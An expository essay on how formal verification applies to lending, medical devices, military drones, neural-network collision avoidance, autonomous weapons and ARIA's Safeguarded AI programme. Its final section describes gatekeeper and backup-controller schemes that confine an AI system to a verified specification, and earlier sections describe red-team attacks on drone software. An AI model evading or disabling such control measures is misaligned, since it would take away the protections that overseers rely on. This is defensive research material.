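Let p be a group's default rate and N its number of applicants. The group has pN defaulters, and the bank correctly refuses pN(1 − FNR) of them. These make up a share PPV of all refusals, so the number of mistaken refusals is

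pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N applicants who would have repaid gives the false-alarm rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, so the false-alarm rates must differ as well. The exception is a precision of 100%, which makes both rates zero. With a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 30%, two groups of 1,000 applicants come out as follows:

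| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 280 | 140 |
| Good borrowers refused | 70 | 35 |
| Good borrowers in total | 600 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 11.7% | 4.4% |

A good borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B. The bank could lower group A's false-alarm rate to 4.4%, but another measure would have to change. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, precision in group A would rise to about 91%, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of default in group A than in group B. If precision stayed at 80%, the bank would miss about 74% of the defaulters in group A.

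Better software can reduce the errors, but it can't remove the conflict while the default rates differ and the bank still refuses some good borrowers. The formula proves that the three requirements are incompatible without favouring any of them. A regulator could choose one, for example by requiring the false-alarm rates to differ by at most one percentage point:

|FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ 0.01

This specification is precise, and a program can check it against a set of records by counting. People who think precision matters more would still object, and no proof could show they are wrong.

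The rule is also hard to apply to real lending because a bank doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate the false-alarm rate, which may change with the economy. A bank could try to prove properties of the decision program itself without such estimates, for instance that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal.

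## What has been verified in healthcare

Some medical requirements, like many financial ones, are comparisons between numbers. A radiotherapy machine can compare the angle of its beam with the angle a doctor prescribed. A patient's need for extra care is much harder to quantify, and the makers of one widely used algorithm used the wrong measure.

### A beam that must match its prescription

Errors in radiotherapy software can be disastrous. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*.

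Since 1984, the University of Washington Medical Center has run a machine that treats tumours resistant to ordinary radiotherapy with a beam of neutrons. The prescription fixes many settings, including the angle of the couch and the positions of 40 steel leaves that shape the beam. Jacky's *EPICS-Based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* describes a control program that replaced one from 1999 and leaves some functions to hardware that can't be reprogrammed.

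Researchers at the university checked this program and the equipment around it. Ernst, Grossman and colleagues, who planned the work, wanted a tool that could analyse part of a design and produce counterexamples. The property they chose covers every prescribed setting i during treatment:

if |actualᵢ − prescribedᵢ| > toleranceᵢ and the operator has not overridden the alarm, the beam turns off

To turn the beam off, the control program reads a sensor and sends a message over a network to an industrial controller, which opens a relay that cuts the power to the particle accelerator. The researchers wrote down what each component must do, then used a tool to check that these requirements together imply the property. The tool checked every sequence of up to ten events, which is enough for all known treatment scenarios but does not prove the property for longer ones. The researchers also confirmed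 that the model allows an ordinary treatment, because a model in which nothing ever happens would satisfy the property vacuously.

The evidence that each component does its part varied in strength:

| Component | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Control program | Automatic proof |
| Industrial controller | Automatic analysis of its program |
| Wiring between relays, older embedded computers, network, moving parts | Expert inspection and review of documents |

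The first version of the model did not assume that the network delivers every message. The tool produced a scenario in which the network lost a message and the beam stayed on, so the researchers added that assumption, based on expert judgement rather than proof. Operators can also override alarms because sensors sometimes fail, but the guarantee no longer applies if they override a genuine one. The check does not cover whether the prescription is right, so a machine that delivers the wrong treatment as prescribed passes.

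The work exposed real errors. The machine can rotate slightly past a full circle, so the program was meant to treat 0° and 360° as the same angle. Instead, it treated any two angles equally far from 180° as the same, so it accepted a beam at 200° when the prescription was 160°. The hospital's engineers had already found this mistake but told the researchers only that a rotation bug existed, and the researchers identified it from the failed proof. Another calculation was right only because a software library contained a bug. Installing a corrected version of the library might have left the beam on when it should have turned off.

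The model and tools came to 2,700 lines of code, and a laptop could run the whole check in under an hour. These figures understate the effort, because the hospital already had a 200-page requirements document that its engineers had written with input from physicists and clinicians. The control program was also unusually easy to verify, because its programmers had avoided the language features that let a program change its own structure while running, so it had a finite number of states. The engineers had written down a similar requirement for an earlier version and concluded that no existing tool could check it.

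Other machines have components that suit this approach. *Safety analysis of software components of a dialysis machine using model checking* (Harrison, Drinnan and colleagues) covers the controller that runs the treatment cycle of a dialysis machine for children, and leaves the rest of the machine to other parts of the risk analysis.

### When cost stood in for need

Health systems in the United States use algorithms to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such algorithm, which affected millions of people. They compared its risk scores with the health of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same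 score.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, describes these predictions as accurate. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients with good access and $1,600 for patients with poor access, and a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000. A patient with good access qualifies with five conditions, at $10,000. A patient with poor access qualifies with six, because five conditions cost $8,000.

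A natural specification for the algorithm would be that, for every patient x,

|score(x) − expected cost(x)| ≤ ε

A proof with ε = 0 would mean that the algorithm predicted expected cost perfectly. Even then, the patient with poor access would need a sixth condition to get help, because the difference in spending is real and the specification omits something people value, as in the theory of omitted attributes.

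The researchers instead asked whether Black and white patients with the same score s have the same average need:

average need(s, Black) = average need(s, white)

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" measured need by the number of active chronic conditions. It simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it, until the difference in health disappeared. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who received extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

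This second condition is as precise as the first, and a hospital can check it against its records. It is still only a proxy for need, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The true gap may therefore have been larger than the study found.

The manufacturer later found the same bias in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. So a better specification was fairly easy to adopt once somebody had compared the scores with patients' health. According to the slides, the software covered an estimated 70 million patients a year, and similar products covered 150 to 200 million.

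### Authorization for a stated use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device for its intended use, which the maker has to state. The law doesn't require the device to be safe for everything someone might do with it. Many devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

For example, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, after finding it substantially equivalent to an existing insulin-dose calculator. Patients need a prescription to use the app, and it may give them insulin instructions only from a plan their clinician has set. A major change to the app's intended use would require a new submission.

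The maker can make some changes, such as adding languages or insulin brands, without asking the FDA again. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists these changes and requires each to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same readings and plan always produce the same dose.

Several of the app's rules would be easy to state formally:

- the dose never exceeds the maximum in the clinician's plan;
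- the dose never changes by more than a fixed amount at once;
- if a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't mention, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The FDA's summary describes software testing, risk analysis and studies in which patients and clinicians tried out the app. It lists no clinical studies and mentions no formal proof of these rules. Authorization therefore provides a different kind of assurance from formal verification, even for a function that engineers could probably verify.

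Patients can report their readings by voice or text. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading. A proof that the algorithm is correct wouldn't rule out this error. The design does prevent the language model from inventing a dose, which is a substantial safeguard.

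### General-purpose models in 2026

UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model, according to McGuireWoods's *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But the trade publication MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson who said after August 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI. The company and the spokesperson may define generative devices differently. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and treats the product as a dose calculator.

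On either account, the FDA has not authorized a general-purpose medical adviser. The devices it has authorized are concentrated in a few fields. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,430 authorizations through 2025. Of these, 76.5% went through the radiology panel and none through a psychiatry panel. The study's lead author suggests that radiology had an advantage because it already used digital images in standard formats, though the study didn't test this. If that is right, some of the concentration has nothing to do with proof or law.

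In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The paper treats a device as riskier the more it acts on its own and the more harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices accept open-ended inputs, that the limits of their intended use may be unclear, and that nobody can test every input. The FDA is therefore considering an approach that resembles the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. Its maker would then have to show that it works under real or realistic clinical conditions.

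The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that each manufacturer would have to evaluate its finished device, even if another company supplied the underlying model. The supplier could give the FDA confidential information about that model, but filing it wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

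The set of authorized products is narrow, but many people already ask health questions of general-purpose models that have no such authorization. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, generative AI had largely escaped FDA regulation, according to *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026). MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's authority. An FDA pilot also exempts some products from authorization before sale while their makers collect data. One of these products provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

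### Whether proof or law keeps devices narrow

Law is the more immediate limit. Suppose UpDoc's maker proved that its algorithm also calculated safe doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The existing clearance excludes those patients, so the company would still need a new application before marketing the algorithm for them. The proof might help with that application.

Relaxing the law would not remove the specification problem. If the FDA allowed a company to sell a device for "any medical question", the company would have no precise definition of correct behaviour to verify the device against, and the agency would have no complete list of cases to test. A stated intended use serves as an informal specification. It makes the task manageable by defining who the patients are, what the device does and what counts as success, which is partly why the regulator requires one, as an engineer would.

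Developers can broaden a device by combining many narrow tasks. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification of software that looks for 182 findings, from bleeding around the brain to blocked bowels, on CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen. The company says it evaluated each finding separately against criteria set in advance. The software looks only for findings on this fixed list, though the company calls it generalist AI. A radiologist still has to review the whole scan, and the FDA has not cleared the product.

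The FDA could also authorize broader AI devices, without waiting for formal proofs, if it licensed them the way doctors are licensed. Nobody has a complete specification of good medical practice, yet society lets doctors treat patients they have never met because they have passed examinations, are supervised and can lose their licence. The reliability of AI devices authorized this way would depend on how well benchmarks predict their behaviour with real patients, and a language model might do well in an examination but fail in ways that a doctor wouldn't.

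### Proofs that clinicians cannot see

A proof about a medical system is of little use to a hospital if its doctors ignore the system. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) argues that guarantees don't produce trust if the people affected can't see them or if they don't address those people's concerns. The paper gives the example of a diagnostic system that engineers have verified for accuracy and fairness. Doctors distrust it because they can't see how it reaches a diagnosis, and administrators hesitate because they don't know who would be liable for a mistake. Salehi Fathabadi warns of "certification theatre", in which a system passes every formal requirement without addressing these concerns.

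The diagnostic example is hypothetical, and Salehi Fathabadi says the paper proposes a framework without testing it on real users. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect that proofs users can't see won't produce trust, but doesn't measure whether they do. Users also may not need to see the proof themselves. Patients accept radiotherapy without reading a safety analysis of the machine because they trust the hospital and its staff. A proof could earn trust in the same indirect way if engineers and regulators could check it and doctors had reason to trust those who checked it.

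Trust can also be undeserved. Health systems relied on the cost-predicting algorithm for years while it passed over sicker patients. A good explanation of its scores might have increased their confidence, since the predictions of cost were accurate. Doctors and patients needed a chance to object that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Salehi Fathabadi's proposed remedy is more convincing for this reason. Under "participatory verification", the people affected help write the specification, challenge its assumptions and review the results in words, diagrams or scenarios. This is a form of validation, and the radiotherapy project offers some support for it. The lead engineer reviewed the researchers' model, and the researchers used feedback from the machine's engineers to decide what evidence each component needed. But these engineers were experts on a single machine. A system with millions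 of users would have to rely on representatives, and Salehi Fathabadi acknowledges that choosing them fairly is difficult.

Some of the proposed specifications also leave the hardest part undefined. One, which Salehi Fathabadi wrote for driverless vehicles, would require in simplified form that for every decision d there is an explanation e such that

comprehensible(e) and supports(e, d)

A proof could establish that an explanation always appears. Experiments with doctors are needed to find out whether a tired doctor on a night shift can understand it, and the answer may differ from one doctor to another.

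The administrators' worry about liability is harder to answer with better explanations. Salehi Fathabadi suggests giving each party a share of responsibility for an outcome, with the shares adding up to 1. A split of 0.4 for a hospital and 0.6 for a software company would meet that condition, but so would 0.9 and 0.1, and a court might accept neither. Hospitals already face a version of this problem. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that it remains unclear who must make sure an AI tool keeps working well after a hospital buys it. Owens thinks the vendors should, but finds that they don't always do so.

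## What has been verified in defence and aviation

The US administration requested about $1.45 trillion for defence for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If money alone could buy broad guarantees for computer systems, the Pentagon should be among the first to have them. Its research agency, DARPA, made a serious attempt at such guarantees through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

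### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles so that remote attackers could not take them over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a hobbyist quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots.

DARPA first hired professional hackers, the Red Team, and gave them six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team soon reached the Little Bird's flight-control computer too, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that the aircraft was immune.

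The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Galois designed a language for much of this work, called Ivory, which rules out memory errors. Ivory deliberately can't express every algorithm, which makes programs written in it easier to analyse. The team proved three properties of the new quadcopter:

- its software makes no memory errors;
- if it acts on a message, the message is authenticated and well-formed;
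- if an authenticated, well-formed message reaches it, the motor controller eventually acts on that message.

The third property is needed because a quadcopter that ignored every message would satisfy the second. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a quadcopter that took an hour to obey an order to turn would still comply. The Red Team had another six weeks, again with all the source code and design documents, and failed to break in.

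Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a military aircraft, so the second phase mixed verified and unverified code. The researchers put a camera application on the quadcopter's mission computer, running on ordinary Linux. The seL4 microkernel, whose proof had taken 11 person-years, kept it apart from the critical software. In idealized form, the separation property is:

if two runs differ only in what the Linux partition does, the critical partition behaves the same in both

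This isolation holds whatever program runs on Linux, so nobody had to specify the camera application. The Red Team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any code there. During a flight they destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter flew on normally. DARPA repeated the attack on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and the Red Team again could not get out of its partition.

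In the third phase, the team added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted zone Z:

position(t) is in Z at every time t

In a demonstration on the Little Bird, neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave its zone.

The Red Team's failed attacks are only test results, but they support the proofs because they tested the whole vehicle, including parts the proofs left out. DARPA organized both the defence and the attack, but it also reports that outsiders failed to hack the drone at DEF CON, a hackers' conference.

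### What HACMS left out, and what it cost

Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access before or during a remote attack. The demonstrations with the maintenance worker and the camera only partly relaxed the second assumption. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The programme dealt with programming errors, not weak passwords or operators who misuse the system. If an authorized operator ordered the quadcopter to fly into a crowd inside its zone, it could obey without violating any of the properties above.

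Public claims have gone beyond what has been proved. AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* quotes Kathleen Fisher, who managed the programme, as calling such systems "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", which is a much weaker claim than "hack-proof". DARPA (2025) claims that its tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" across nearly all existing and future defence systems, which is too strong if it includes vulnerabilities in hardware or in the people who hold the keys. Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever prove all software fully correct, and advised engineers to verify the parts on which everything else depends.

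While the programme was under way, Security Affairs reported an estimated cost of $60 million over four years. This is neither a final total nor an estimate of what a contractor would pay to protect one more aircraft with the finished tools. Proof can be worth the cost in aviation because, according to the same report, fixing one bug in an aircraft's control system often means recertifying the whole aircraft.

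### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The HACMS proofs covered code written by people or their tools. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard example for proofs about behaviour that a neural network has learned. It advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near.

An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are at similar altitudes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters, a figure that *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) also gives. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 take up about 2.4 megabytes.

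A network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder, with 0 meaning straight ahead;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, with π meaning the opposite heading;
- v, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second;
- w, the intruder's speed in feet per second.

It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

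Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One says that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The conditions on the inputs, with angles in radians, are:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980, w ≥ 960

For every input that meets them, the scores must satisfy:

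min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict

The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in this range that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. It treats each neuron's weighted sum b and its output f as separate unknowns. The simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities, finds values that fit all the linear conditions but may break the rule f = max(0, b). If it finds b = −2 and f = 1, for instance, the solver can set f to 0 and then repair any linear conditions this breaks. If a neuron keeps breaking the rule, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron off and one with it on. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

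The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the solver still has to try every on/off pattern. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, explains that many neurons never need splitting. The results of 2017 for three of the properties show how much the time varied:

| Property | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming intruder close ahead: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | About 8 hours |
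| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | About 110 hours for the 41 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | About 23 hours |

The solver took about 11 minutes per network on average to check the first property and nearly three hours per network to check the second, counting only the networks it finished. The last row shows that the method can also reveal faults. The trusted base includes the solver and its floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

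### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The first property in the table guarantees less than it seems to. At the speeds it covers, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so when they are 1,800 feet apart, they are less than a second from collision. An aircraft flying at 980 feet per second that began turning at 3 degrees per second would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd piece of advice at a point when even good advice would probably come too late to prevent a collision.

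Passengers and people on the ground care whether the aircraft collide. To state that, let s₀ be the positions, headings and speeds at the start of an encounter, and let N(s) be the networks' advice in situation s. A world model F gives the situation at the next step:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, N(sₜ))

The encounter is safe if, for every permitted start s₀ and every step t, the distance between the aircraft stays above some minimum d.

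In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked whether the original networks' advice could lead to a collision. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the cells that could lead to one. Their model favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately and manoeuvred ideally, and an intruder that flew straight. Where the method could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision.

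The earlier proofs remained valid because they did not cover whether the aircraft would miss each other. The missing specification was easy to write here because the minimum distance is a number and two aircraft in smooth flight obey simple equations. The networks were a research prototype, so the result is not evidence about aircraft in service.

### How far network verification reaches in 2026

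Since then, researchers have developed faster solvers and compared them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The networks and specifications came in standard formats, and the tools ran on hardware of equal cost. Since 2022, the competition's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

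Size is a poor measure of progress, however, because it matters what the proof is about. For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness. If the network gives image x the label y, then for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε, and for every other label k:

score(x′, y) > score(x′, k)

When ε is small, most neurons can't switch between on and off, so even a large network may be practical to verify. But the proof covers only images very similar to x. Robustness also doesn't imply accuracy, since a network that labels every image a tree is perfectly robust. If the property also requires y to be the correct label, a person has to supply that label for each x, and the proof still covers only images very similar to the labelled ones.

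Galois' *Formal methods + AI* explains why nobody can simply specify correct labels everywhere. That would require a formula for distinguishing arrays of pixels that show a stop sign from those that show a tree, and people use machine learning for such tasks because they have no such formula. Galois adds that most verification methods for trained models still work only on relatively small ones. *Conv-Reluplex*, published in November 2026, still cites the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks.

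### Distinction and proportionality

An autonomous weapon would have to recognize far more than a stop sign, because the law of armed conflict imposes two duties on anyone who plans an attack. Under distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they must not attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Both duties appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, although it accepts both duties in its own military law.

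For an attack a and the information i available beforehand, a specification might begin like this:

if the weapon carries out a, then LawfulTarget(a, i) and not Excessive(Harm(a, i), Advantage(a, i))

The logic is trivial, and all the difficulty is in the terms:

| Term | What a formal definition would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Military objective | Whether a bridge or power station that soldiers and civilians share is a target, and for how long |
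| Civilian | When a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection, and when it returns |
| Out of combat | Which gestures count as surrender, and which wounds end a soldier's part in the fighting |
| Expected harm | Which delayed effects count, such as deaths in a hospital that loses electricity |
| Military advantage | How to measure the value of destroying a radar against that of delaying a convoy |
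| Excessive | How much civilian harm a given advantage can justify |

An engineer could replace the last condition with the rule H ≤ k × A, where H is the expected number of civilian deaths and A is the advantage in some unit. Someone would then have to choose k, the number of deaths that one unit of advantage justifies. A planner who doubled the estimate of A would double the deaths that the rule permits, and a proof that the weapon obeys the rule would still hold. Lawyers also judge an attack by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, so the eventual number of deaths doesn't settle whether it was lawful.

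Distinction also poses a perception problem. A network can learn from pictures of stop signs, which look much alike, but a farmer with a rifle may look identical to a fighter with one, and their legal status depends on what they are doing and why.

Partial specifications are possible here too. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it". Engineers could prove a literal version of this with a weapons geofence, which would permit firing only inside a zone Z and before a time T. This would be useful but would not distinguish between the people inside the zone. In the Iranian city of Minab, a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children, according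 to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Whatever caused that strike, a zone around such a base protects the school only if whoever draws it knows the school is there.

### What US policy requires instead of proof

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023. It requires a review process for such weapons and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a more basic problem, which is that people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

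In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. His memorandum, as quoted in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which are aims rather than specifications. The memorandum also calls for tests of security and reliability.

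The Senate Armed Services Committee went into more detail that month in its draft of the annual defence act. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and switch to manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. Another clause would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The draft also sets criteria for "verification", but a testing office would judge whether weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

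Some of these requirements would suit formal verification. A rule on intervention could require that the weapon fire no shot more than one second after a valid stop command reaches it. Because an enemy may jam the command, a second rule could forbid firing whenever the weapon has received no valid signal for ten seconds. Both rules resemble the message properties that the HACMS team proved. Proving both would still not show that an operator had enough time or information to judge a target.

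Military doctrine may reduce the human role in targeting. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's targeting principles, revised in April 2026, describe future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't include them. A Pentagon official told reporters that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

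### What large budgets have bought

Defence buyers have obtained strong guarantees for a few properties and have begun to extend these guarantees to more systems. DARPA reports that it has used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The guarantees for each system still cover only a few properties.

Formal methods have spread slowly. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, and that contractors would then use the same skills on insulin pumps and pacemakers. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, Congress responded to DARPA's HACMS programme with a clause telling the Pentagon to study such methods. DARPA later offered to pay for retrofits, with a red team attacking each system before and after the work. Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program* describes joint projects with the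 Army, the Navy and NASA that were still measuring how much time, money and expertise the methods take.

The Pentagon's software rules of September 2026 treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* lists the remedies as code review, security testing and, for critical functions, human approval. Memory safety and message authentication have had precise specifications for years, so a lack of specifications doesn't explain why the rules rely on review and testing. Cost, a shortage of experts and the wish for speed are more likely reasons.

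Spending plans suggest that speed and quantity come first. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, roughly 900 times the early estimate for HACMS. The Pentagon also wants to begin operating an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its approved mission is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). So the sector hasn't really tested how far a large budget could extend verification, and more money would not by itself define "excessive".

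The separation property of seL4 is the broadest guarantee that defence money has helped to put into aircraft, because it holds for any program in the partition, including an AI system that nobody could specify. It would stop such a system from taking over the flight controls. But if the critical software accepted a list of targets from that system, the separation proof would not establish that any target on it was lawful.

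## Attempts at guarantees for general-purpose AI

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that AI could run complex systems such as electricity grids under mathematical guarantees. The programme applies the framework of world model, specification and verifier. ARIA has since dropped much of the original plan and moved the programme towards cybersecurity.

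### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, objects that testing an AI model covers only a finite set of prompts. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe answer, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1% for prompts chosen in the same way. But users may choose prompts differently, or build the model into larger programs that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a limit p that holds for every starting condition C in an infinite family I:

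for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Dalrymple proposed establishing such limits with a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only within an agreed specification for one application. AI models would help experts build the world model and write the specification. The models would also search for proofs and train a controller that is easy to verify. A backup controller would take over if the safety check on the main one failed.

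One of Dalrymple's example specifications concerns harm. In simplified form, it requires

P(the AI controller's actions injure someone whom inaction would have spared) ≤ p

A controller that does nothing during a preventable blackout meets this condition, but Dalrymple's plan also included specifications of success.

Each part of the programme addressed an objection to verified AI:

| Part | Objection | What ARIA did later |
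|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it |
| Machine learning | Training AI to meet such a specification can't compete economically | Cancelled it and moved £18 million to tooling |
| Applications | Organizations would use ordinary AI anyway | Dropped a call for physical applications and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects |

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part that November. New AI models had repeatedly exceeded Dalrymple's expectations over the previous year. Dalrymple now expected general models to soon gain many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team, and thought ARIA would probably not find a team worth funding.

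ARIA then dropped its call for physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, those projects would have demonstrated a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA says rapid progress has proved this assumption false.

The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds a political reason. The programme had hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks this consensus is less likely to come in time and wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with secure software and hardware.

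ARIA kept the work on languages for world models and on tools that help people write and check specifications. Ammann expects these tools to matter more as AI takes over the proofs. Physical projects already under way will also finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Energy, transport and medical devices remain possible later applications, although the programme ends in 2027.

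For some scientific models, Ammann suggests verifying consistency rather than correctness. A simple epidemic model, for example, divides a population of N people into those who can catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered (R). A program could prove that S + I + R = N at every step, meaning the model never adds or loses people. The proof would not show that the model's infection rate is right.

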